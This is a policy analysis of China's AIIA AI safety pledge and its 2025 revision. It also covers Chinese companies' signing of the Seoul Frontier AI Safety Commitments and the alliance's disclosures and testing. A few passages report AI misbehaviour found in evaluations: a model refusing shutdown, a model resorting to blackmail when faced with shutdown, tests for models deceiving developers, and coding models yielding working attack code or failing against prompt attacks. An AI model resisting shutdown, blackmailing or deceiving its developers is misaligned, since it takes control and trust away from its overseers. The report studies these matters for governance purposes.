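The phrase about outputs could mislead English readers the most. In Chinese it is part of a sentence about trade secrets, private information and users' files, so the companies are promising only that their models won't leak these things. The English version makes it a separate sentence, which a reader could take as a promise to control everything a model produces.

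In the preamble, the English "unpredictable" is also a little stronger than the Chinese "hard to foresee". The Chinese text is about earning the trust of society, while the English one addresses the international community, which fits the organisers' interest in a foreign audience. The Chinese version is firmer on transparency, where companies promise to "publicly disclose" a model's functions and limitations rather than provide "clear information".

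The new English title also suggests a change that did not happen. CAICT added "security" in July 2025, but the Chinese word was *anquan* all along. By contrast, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, the new name reflected a greater emphasis on national security and crime.

### What is missing

The AIIA pledge contains none of the following:

- any mention of human extinction or catastrophe
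- nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks
- AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being shut down
- numerical thresholds for risk
- a promise to halt development or withhold a model
- penalties for companies that break their word

The pledge is silent about weapons and loss of control, and political sensitivity can hardly explain why. TC260 had addressed both three months earlier, in a framework published in September 2024 (AGORA, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, 2024). The committee warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended, among other measures, keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training data. It also raised the possibility that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.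 An executive who wanted official backing for talking about these dangers would have found more to cite in the framework than in the pledge.

CAICT discusses severe risks openly elsewhere. Its 2026 report describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials. It also cites safety tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time when faced with shutdown. CAICT also considers it highly uncertain whether an AI more intelligent than humans would act in line with humanity's core interests. The models named in these examples are American, so the examples would not have embarrassed any of the pledge's signatories.

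Singer gives an economic explanation for the lack of red lines, or fixed limits on dangerous capabilities. The government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and strict limits could have looked like overregulation. The range of signatories may be another reason. A limit on what a model knows about pathogens has little relevance to a facial-recognition company, and CAICT needed a text that suited all seventeen signatories.

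CAICT notes that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons, which may help explain why the pledge has no numbers. But a company can promise to test its models for dangerous knowledge without knowing the probability of an attack.

Other Chinese institutions have been more specific. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. A follow-up report evaluated 18 models against these red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. CAICT itself now recommends that developers set "risk criteria" that determine how much frontier risk they will accept. It gives the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a model's risk level affects whether the company may deploy it.

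The missing promise to stop matters more in practice than the missing numbers. According to the UK government's summary, signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. A company bound only by the AIIA pledge could find a serious danger in testing, follow its own procedure, and still release the model.

The AIIA pledge's lack of penalties is normal for a voluntary pledge. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several American technology companies signed a joint agreement on frontier AI at the White House. China National Radio's report on the signing, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), notes that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that its text lists no punishments either. But the American companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to bring in independent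 outside reviewers. The AIIA pledge contains no similar promises.

### What changed in the 2025 Framework

The July 2025 revision left most of the pledge as it was:

| Part | Change from the AIIA pledge |
|---|---|
| Preamble | CnAISDA's members now launch the commitments, under CAICT's lead. The description of risk is essentially the same. |
| I. Safety teams and baselines | No change of substance. The English has "security and safety" where it had "safety". |
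| II. Testing | No change of substance |
| III. Data security | No change of substance. A user's uploaded "database" becomes a "knowledge base" in English. |
| IV. Infrastructure | No change of substance |
| V. Transparency | No change of substance |
| VI. Frontier research | Adds the prevention of misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Drops agents, embodied AI, bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". |
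| VII. International cooperation | New. Companies will join global discussions, share methods of managing risk, and support public education and training. |

CAICT's announcement highlighted the new material on frontier risks and international cooperation but did not mention the deletions. Concordia AI noticed that Commitment VI no longer referred to agents or embodied AI, and that the new version did not define "frontier risks".

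The revision does strengthen Commitment VI in one way. In 2024 companies promised to assess the risks of frontier applications, and in 2025 they also promised to prevent misuse. The phrase "high-risk scenarios" could well include weapons, but a signatory could apply it to fraud or fake videos instead. CAICT's Yu Xiaohui warned about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the session where CAICT released the Framework, but that warning is not in the text.

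Misuse, however, involves a person using an AI system to do harm. "Uncontrollable elements" was the only phrase in the six commitments that could clearly cover a system acting against its operators' wishes, and nothing in the 2025 Framework replaces it. In the new Commitment VII, companies promise to share experience of managing risks but don't specify which risks.

The 2025 Framework therefore has more on severe misuse and less on loss of control than the original. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds "marginally more emphasis" on preventing frontier risks, and Concordia AI reaches a similar view. That fairly describes what CAICT added, but CAICT also made deletions, and overall the revision is no clearer about severe risk than the original.

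CAICT's announcement gives no reason for dropping agents, but a loss of interest seems unlikely, because its 2026 report discusses their vulnerabilities at some length. Chinese officials have also become more explicit about severe risks. In September 2025, two months after the Framework, TC260 issued a second version of its own document, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the TC260 document's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge reaching people who could misuse it, so the phrase does not always mean an AI system escaping human control.

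President Xi Jinping used the term "loss of control" (失控) in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, the first time he is known to have used it specifically about AI. DigiChina's *Forum* suggests he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI with harmful goals of its own. The conference also returned to the subject that CAICT had removed a year earlier. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* says that AI must always remain under human control and that agents must have clearly defined authority to make decisions.

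The China Internet Association's pact that July also covered agents, but only as a threat to personal information. iFeng's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) reports that Wei Ran, CAICT's chief engineer, presented the pact's main points. The 31 initial signatories must manage risks whenever they collect, store or process data.

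## Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that builds large language models, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below them. The AIIA pledge, which Zhipu signed seven months later, contains neither promise.

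The British and South Korean governments organized this pledge, and no Chinese body is known to have helped write it. Zhipu's signature is therefore a good test of whether a Chinese company needs a state-linked Chinese document before it will make commitments about severe risks.

### Why Zhipu signed and others did not

Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they had realised that international governance of AI would need the support of companies in both leading countries. He does not name the companies or give their answers, but argues that lack of interest was not necessarily why most of them stayed away. MiniMax and 01.AI fit that view because both signed less than nine months after the summit, though it is unclear whether anyone had approached them in 2024.

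Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already signed a strong statement about AI risk. In March 2024, ten weeks before the Seoul summit, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on five red lines for AI: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception. Zhang and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* noted that neither had previously expressed major concerns about such risks, and that the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete measures. ByteDance did not sign the Seoul commitments, even though Li had signed the Beijing statement.

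The identity of Zhipu's investors doesn't explain its decision to sign either. The Hindu named Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi as Zhipu's backers. None of the four signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and Tencent did sign the AIIA pledge that December, so they were willing to make safety promises, but only in the domestic document.

Commercial ambition is a more likely motive. According to Singer, Zhipu ranked third in market share among Chinese companies that supply language models to businesses. The Seoul list placed it alongside the best-known American laboratories, which would help a start-up looking for customers or money abroad. Zhipu has since listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, and the Beijing municipal government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes growing interest in Chinese model developers among international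 investors. But the listing came long after the summit, and Zhipu is not known to have given foreign business as a reason for signing.

Zhang's statement at the time, made for the UK government's announcement, was more general. He called for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". He linked this to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, but did not mention thresholds, weapons or halting a model. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that posed extreme risks.

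Only Zhipu, the Canadian start-up Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates supplied statements from their chief executives. The statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from executives in charge of global affairs, and Google DeepMind's came from its general counsel. Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, used the joint pledge to speak personally about safety, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about personal exposure would predict.

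The Beijing conference of June 2024 fits the hypothesis better. There, according to Concordia AI, Zhang highlighted Zhipu's participation in the Seoul commitments. The heads of Baichuan and Moonshot, who had no pledge to cite, made much more alarming remarks. A pledge can evidently let an executive talk about safety without describing a catastrophe. But Concordia AI summarizes Zhang's remarks in half a sentence, so he may well have said more.

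Like Zhang, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed a statement personally. Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua University, is listed on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website as a signatory of a later statement from Venice, dated September 2024. It called for developers to have safety frameworks and for governments to coordinate their oversight. Zhipu's leaders kept signing such statements, so they were probably not using a corporate pledge to avoid taking personal positions.

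Zhipu did not sign the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung and other companies adopted at a side event on 22 May, as reported in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). None of the pledge's 14 signatories was Chinese.

### What the Seoul text requires

The Seoul commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs and a list of general good practices. They apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company with less capable models could therefore argue that the commitments do not yet cover anything it has built.

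The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life cycle. It must do so before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take account of what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how well the safeguards work.
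2. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close each model is to a threshold.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. These might include changing how a model behaves or protecting its unreleased weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need in order to run it.
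4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes a safety framework that covers all this. The original deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Suppose a company decides its models must never give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous virus. It would test for this ability, perhaps several times during training. If a model had it, the company might train the model to refuse such requests and then let testers try to get around the refusals. If the testers kept succeeding, the company could not release the model. It might also have to stop developing the model, for instance if it could not protect the weights from theft.

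This procedure's weak point is that the company makes every important judgement. It chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, so it could set the threshold too high for any model to reach. To limit this, the commitments require companies to set thresholds that allow someone to assess whether a model has breached them, and to explain what part, "if at all", outsiders play in checking their work. But a company could answer that outsiders play no part, and breaking any of the commitments carries no penalty.

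Companies may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should then share those details with "trusted actors", including their home government where appropriate. The text also suggests that home governments help define the thresholds. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. The British and South Korean organisers thus gave Chinese officials a possible role in a document that those officials had not written. No public evidence suggests that a Chinese agency has taken up this role.

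Outsiders can check the published framework more easily than any other part of the procedure. After the World AI Conference of July 2025, AI Frontiers judged that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

### The Seoul commitments and the AIIA pledge compared

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets thresholds for severe risks and explains them with examples | Each company defines "realistic" risk baselines, which it need not publish |
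| Halting | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No promise to halt |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, and public updates if the approach changes | Information on safety measures and on each model's capabilities, limits and risks, with no deadline in the text |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures on release |
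| Data security | Protection for unreleased model weights, but no clause on training data or users' data | Measures against data poisoning, encryption and access controls |
| Convener | The British and South Korean governments | AIIA, with CAICT as drafter |

Both documents commit companies to red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and more research on risk. The Seoul text is more specific about red-teaming, which should look for "severe and novel threats" and involve both company staff and outsiders. The AIIA pledge requires expert testing but doesn't require outside testers.

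The difference on open-source models matters for Chinese companies because many of them publish their models' weights, and a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. The Seoul text requires companies to protect unreleased weights, but that requirement doesn't cover dangerous models that a company chooses to publish. The AIIA pledge addresses open release directly, but lets each company decide what counts as "appropriate". The Seoul commitments have no clause on open release, but they would probably be stricter in practice. Publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it, so a signatory would first have to judge whether the risks stayed below its thresholds.

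The AIIA pledge goes further than the Seoul commitments on data security. A company that signed only the Seoul commitments could be careless with its users' files without breaking any specific promise. The two texts are therefore partly complementary.

### Why the Chinese text has no red lines

CAICT appears to have borrowed wording from the Seoul commitments but left out their main feature. Singer's economic explanation is that fixed limits could have looked like overregulation. The Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA gives this some support. It found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was promoting AI innovation for economic growth.

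Chinese officials were already using the language of red lines, which complicates this explanation. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. Concordia AI (2024) also recorded that Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, stressed at a Shanghai forum that July that CAICT's safety benchmark helped to assess red lines or bottom lines in AI development and use. But an official can call something a red line without obliging any company to stop there, so Singer's explanation still works if CAICT wanted to avoid the obligation rather than the language.

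Another possible reason is CAC's registry, which already lets the state decide which chatbots and image generators reach the public. Before launch, developers must test each model against a bank of questions and give CAC access to it, and both provincial and national officials must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered, 238 of them that year. CAICT may have seen little need for companies to promise to withhold dangerous models when CAC could already block them. It may also have been reluctant to write release criteria that overlapped with CAC's.

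As a safeguard, though, registration is a poor replacement for the Seoul procedure. Its tests focus on political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a model that could help someone make a weapon might still pass. Registration applies when a company offers a service to the public, whereas a Seoul signatory may have to stop work on a model during development.

A third explanation comes from Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of a proposed national AI law. At the same Shanghai forum, Zhang pointed out limits to governing AI by level of risk and described China's approach as based instead on values, an approach that separates immediate risks from uncertain future effects. Drafters who shared this view might have doubted that a company could set a meaningful threshold for a danger nobody had yet seen. But Zhang also called China a "leading follower" in AI whose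 rules must encourage development, which is close to Singer's argument. CAICT has more recently advised developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, which also makes a firm objection to thresholds unlikely.

CAICT has not published its reasons, and these explanations could all be true. Singer's has the most support because it matches what Chinese leaders and their advisers said about their priorities. Registration may explain why leaving out the promise to halt seemed acceptable.

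### What the Chinese government did in Seoul

The summit's leaders met online on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. China's government took part only in the ministers' meeting. It was not invited to the leaders' session, as had also been the case at the Bletchley summit, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The leaders' session produced the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union adopted. Because China was not invited to that session, its absence from the declaration is not evidence of its views on AI.

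The ministers' meeting is more informative, because China attended. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese academics, civil society groups and "top companies" also attended, and that China took part in the safety discussions.

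Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then signed a statement agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as AI that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons, or AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China did not sign, as The Independent and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. None of these accounts gives China's reason. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, so it did not object in principle to signing an AI safety text with Western governments.

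Zhipu went further than the Chinese government. Within two days, the company had promised to set thresholds for severe risk, while the government had stayed out of an agreement to develop them.

Other people from China spoke in favour of limits at the summit. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the ministers' session that countries should agree on red lines, test for early signs that a model was approaching them and prepare responses, according to remarks Concordia AI later published. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, welcomed the companies' commitments in the British announcement and wanted their thresholds to be compatible. Neither runs an AI developer or speaks for the government, but their remarks make it less likely that Zhipu's pledge touched on a forbidden subject.

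### Whether Beijing approved of the signature

There is no public evidence that any Chinese ministry approved Zhipu's signature beforehand, endorsed it afterwards or objected to it. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, visited the company on 2 March 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* (2024). Zhipu could therefore have asked for permission to sign, but the visit does not show that it did, since the same round of visits included Baidu and Baichuan, neither of which signed in Seoul.

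The state-run newspaper China Daily covered Zhipu's signing the day after the summit. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024) reports in one neutral sentence that Zhipu and fifteen other companies had agreed to the commitments. The article includes praise for the pledge from a Hong Kong business group and no criticism of Zhipu. After that, officials almost certainly knew that Zhipu had signed.

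Zhipu also suffered no visible harm. Zhang talked about the commitments at a conference in Beijing the following month, and that December the company joined the AIIA pledge. In 2026 the Beijing city government called Zhipu's stock market listing a milestone. This record shows at most that officials tolerated the signing. It would look much the same if they had privately approved, or had decided the matter was too small to deserve a response.

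Unlike the AIIA pledge, the Seoul commitments were not a sanctioned channel, because no Chinese official or state-linked body organised them or is known to have approved them. Zhipu could not tell a critic at home that a ministry's think tank had written the words. Its decision to sign, and the statement its chief executive gave the British government to publish, suggest that a Chinese company could discuss severe risks without that kind of protection.

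The number of signatories is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which official backing makes companies more willing to sign but is not essential. One Chinese company signed the foreign governments' pledge at the summit, and seventeen signed the domestic one seven months later. But the domestic pledge was also less demanding, so companies may have chosen it to avoid stricter obligations rather than because they were worried about signing a foreign text.

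### MiniMax and 01.AI join

The British government added four companies to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the American chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic AI. MiniMax, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models.

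All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, all of them start-ups, had by then also signed the AIIA pledge. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in at least two of them but did not sign the Seoul text, and neither did DeepSeek, Baidu or Huawei. The four additions account for all the growth that CAICT had counted in the list by September 2025, so fourteen of the AIIA pledge's seventeen first signatories had not signed the Seoul commitments.

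A start-up may have more to gain than a large company from appearing on an international list. Large companies already have foreign customers who know them, and their many dealings with Chinese regulators could make them warier of signing a foreign government's document. No large Chinese company has publicly explained its absence, so this is a guess.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed a Chinese pledge before the Seoul commitments, an order Singer considers typical of China. But the approaching Paris summit explains their timing equally well, and it would also explain why Nvidia and Magic AI, which had not signed a Chinese pledge, joined then. The Seoul text required signatories to publish their safety frameworks by the summit, so the new signatories had three days if that deadline applied to them.

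MiniMax and 01.AI also joined with much less ceremony than Zhipu. In May 2024 the British government had published a statement by Zhipu's Zhang Peng alongside those of other companies' executives. When MiniMax and 01.AI joined, it updated a web page, and the change log of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only that it had added "additional organisations". The two companies could thus commit to thresholds and a promise to halt without their chief executives having to say anything at the announcement.

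## What signatories disclosed through the alliance

CAICT asked the signatories of the AIIA pledge to send details about their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed. That July, CAICT and AIIA put summaries of the companies' practices on a joint website.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT planned to compile a guide to best practices. The guide needed typical examples, and it hardly mattered which company supplied them. But anyone who wants to hold a company to its promises needs to know what that company did. The two American documents that CAICT recommended as references, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are more useful for this because each company describes its own rules under its own name.

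Outsiders have few official sources to use instead. Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University draws this from an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, which he summarizes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

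### Who signed and who reported

The website listed 22 signatories when Concordia AI described it in the summer of 2025. Five companies had joined the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is best known for building large language models. Moonshot and StepFun, which were missing from the first list, had still not signed.

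That same week, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement in which Chinese and foreign experts cited increasing evidence that advanced AI systems may deceive humans and escape their control. The AIIA pledge contains no warning this alarming. As with Baichuan and Moonshot a year earlier, a leader of a company outside the pledge had addressed severe risk in public. But signing as one of many probably exposed Zhu less personally than a speech would have.

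CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. AIIA grew much faster, gaining 337 members in 2025, and now has 1,439, according to SESEC, so alliance members evidently don't have to sign the pledge. The five additions also attracted little attention abroad. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, refers to 17 companies, according to China Daily.

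Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed practices in July 2025, and the other four apparently did not. CAICT's report doesn't name the companies in either group. Because the first list of signatories had seventeen companies, at least one of the eighteen must have joined later. If all five later signatories disclosed practices, only thirteen of the original seventeen did.

The website lists the eighteen companies' disclosures as 43 practices, grouped under the pledge's six commitments. If every company had reported once on each commitment, there would be 108 reports. If each practice is one company's report on one commitment, the companies averaged 2.4 reports each and covered at most 40 percent of those 108.

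That condition may not hold. CAICT calls the entries "typical practices" (典型实践), which could mean that each example comes from a single company. Concordia AI calls them "common practices", which suggests that CAICT merged similar answers. If it did, the 43 entries could represent reports from all eighteen companies on all six commitments. The 40 percent figure is a reason to ask CAICT how it compiled the list, but it doesn't prove that companies ignored most of the pledge.

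### What the disclosures reveal

The 43 practices include the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. CAICT had specifically requested evaluation datasets in March, but its summary does not mention them. The summary lists only examples, however, so some companies may have described their datasets.

CAICT's report does not attribute any of the 43 practices to a named company. Concordia AI found the entries "relatively generic", with no detailed information about how individual companies handle safety. CAICT was more positive, writing that the eighteen companies had responded actively and that their concrete actions were making AI safety governance deeper and more practical.

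Both assessments can be true. Getting eighteen competitors to answer a voluntary request within months is an organizational achievement, and Concordia AI took the update as a sign that CAICT was still promoting the pledge. But CAICT was judging its own project, and Concordia AI's finding matters more for anyone trying to learn what a company does about risk, because none of the 43 entries shows how Baidu, for example, decides whether a model is safe to release.

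Parts of CAICT's report support Concordia AI. In its chapter on the industry's problems, CAICT writes that typical cases, defensive techniques and vulnerability data are still scattered among companies, with no shared platform for exchanging them. The disclosure website had been running for about six months by then. CAICT would have had less reason to raise this problem if the website's entries had been detailed enough for other companies to learn from.

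CAICT also observes that in large companies one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate the rest of the group. This limits what a disclosure about team structure can prove, because a company may truthfully report that it has a safety team even if the team has no power to delay a product.

In discussing severe risks, CAICT's report uses OpenAI's framework to show how a developer might decide how much frontier risk to accept. For tests of whether a model is deceiving its developers, it cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the British evaluation group Apollo Research, among others. It doesn't cite a Chinese company in either passage, although eighteen signatories had already reported on matters such as risk baselines and red-teaming. This is probably because none had disclosed anything comparable, though CAICT may also have preferred not to single out one signatory.

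CAICT is quite willing to name signatories when the subject is ordinary security:

- **China Mobile** issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, services and applications.
- **Tencent** built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for known weaknesses.
- **iFlytek** audits the code of its training platforms and looks for ways in which an intruder could gain access.
- **Ant Group** put a "safety fence" around its assistant Zhixiaobao, with software that analyses users' intentions and emotions.

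These descriptions are short, but each gives information about a particular company. CAICT could presumably have described the 43 practices in the same way.

A disclosure that doesn't name the company exposes an executive even less than signing the pledge does, because neither the executive nor the company has to answer for it. But nothing CAICT or Concordia AI reports from the 43 practices concerns catastrophic risk, so there is no sign that companies used this anonymity to say anything an executive would have been afraid to say.

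### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

DeepSeek signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", apparently meaning the 2025 Framework. Its absence would mean little unless other companies had signed the Framework. If they had and DeepSeek refused, China's best-known AI start-up might have been backing away from its safety promises.

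No public document shows that any company signed the Framework, which CnAISDA launched in July 2025. Its listed initiators are CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions rather than companies. The Framework has no list of signatories like the one at the end of the December 2024 pledge, which gave the registered names of seventeen companies.

The Framework is a set of commitments, with a promise to treat them as a code of conduct. It could still have been a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, which would explain the missing names, but "plan" describes the text poorly. The plan for future work is in the accompanying notice, where CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the Framework into practice.

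That phrase probably refers to the companies that had signed the AIIA pledge. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, which suggests a single continuing list of signatories. CAICT's January 2026 report also gives 22 as the number of signatories to the December 2024 pledge and mentions no signatures for the Framework. The eighteen companies also reported on the original six commitments rather than the Framework's seven.

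The available evidence therefore does not support the claim that DeepSeek withdrew or refused. It signed the only version with a public list of companies, and there is no known later list that omits it. Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have known of a private list or an event that DeepSeek skipped, but their article does not mention one. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was among the eighteen companies that disclosed practices, because CAICT's report does not name them.

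No company is publicly known to have agreed to the promises on misuse and international cooperation that the Framework added, though CAICT may regard the earlier signatories as bound by them. The Framework is therefore not evidence that Alibaba or Tencent, for example, made a new promise about misuse.

### Checking whether the disclosures are true

CAICT planned from the start to use both disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证) to put the Framework into practice, as its July 2025 notice shows. Six months later, its report still described this testing as something the industry could do in future. The tests would use sandboxes (controlled test environments) and outside partners to confirm that companies' disclosures are true and that their safety measures work.

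Tests could settle some of these questions better than others. If a company discloses that it trains its chatbot to resist hidden malicious instructions, a tester could feed the chatbot such instructions in a controlled environment and count how often it obeys. The tester would need internal records or interviews to confirm that the company's own experts ran this test before release, or to check a claim about who leads the safety team.

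CAICT has tested models from three signatories. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it published full results for 15 open-source coding models in November 2025, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

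All three companies had promised in the AIIA pledge to red-team their models before release. The poor results don't prove they broke this promise. A company could have run the tests, found the weaknesses and released the model anyway, which the pledge allows. Some of the models may also predate the pledge.

To verify a disclosure, someone would have to compare what a company said about its red-teaming with how its models performed. Outsiders can't easily do this, because CAICT's report doesn't name the companies behind the 43 practices, and ChinAI notes that CAICT has anonymized most of its test results. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI links the two high-risk ratings to a particular company. CAICT presumably knows which company submitted each practice and how each model scored, so it could make the comparison privately.

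CAICT's tests for 2026 are more open in one respect, since CAICT planned to publicize the results. It invited companies to register their models and products for evaluation in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. The categories included coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. But taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad score can stay away. The certificates would show only how a product performed on CAICT's tests, not whether the company's earlier disclosures were accurate.

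It may take longer for severe risks to be tested at all. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very serious but unlikely in the near term. The second version of its safety benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* points out that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark. The first results of 2026 were for AI agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

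### What followed in 2026

There is no publicly known second round of disclosures, 23rd signatory or completed check of the 2025 disclosures. At AIIA's plenary on 3 February 2026, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, listed stronger industry self-discipline among five priorities for the year. The alliance presented six research products there, including the new benchmark, but SESEC's account of the meeting includes no update on the pledge.

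The World AI Conference that July, a year after the release of the 2025 Framework, would have been a natural occasion for another round. Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) lists the main documents released there as two action plans, an initiative on trust between AI agents and a collection of case studies. CnAISDA also organized a closed-door discussion of safety evaluation and standards at the conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). This evidence can't rule out a further round, because a small update to the disclosure website could have gone unnoticed.

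AIIA had meanwhile moved on to agents. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI. CAICT may already have had such a document in mind when it removed agents from the 2025 Framework, though it has not said so. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China that winter, the alliance began collecting best practices from cloud providers and running security tests. CAICT had planned much the same method for the AIIA pledge, but this time testing started almost at once. Several government agencies had already publicly warned about OpenClaw's weaknesses, which gave the alliance a more urgent reason to test than the general promises of 2024 had.

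The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October 2026 also contain no news of the pledge. They do report steps by individual signatories, including a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model.

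## What outside reviewers found in the companies' own publications

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. Chinese developers also rarely publish safety results for particular models. SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, found such results for 31 of 857 releases. A company's own publications are the main public evidence of what it does about risk, because the alliance's disclosure website doesn't name the companies behind its entries.

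These reviews can only measure what companies publish, so a company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private looks the same as one that doesn't test at all. DeepSeek may be the first kind. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, it has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but has not made those evaluations public.

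### Whether Zhipu published a framework

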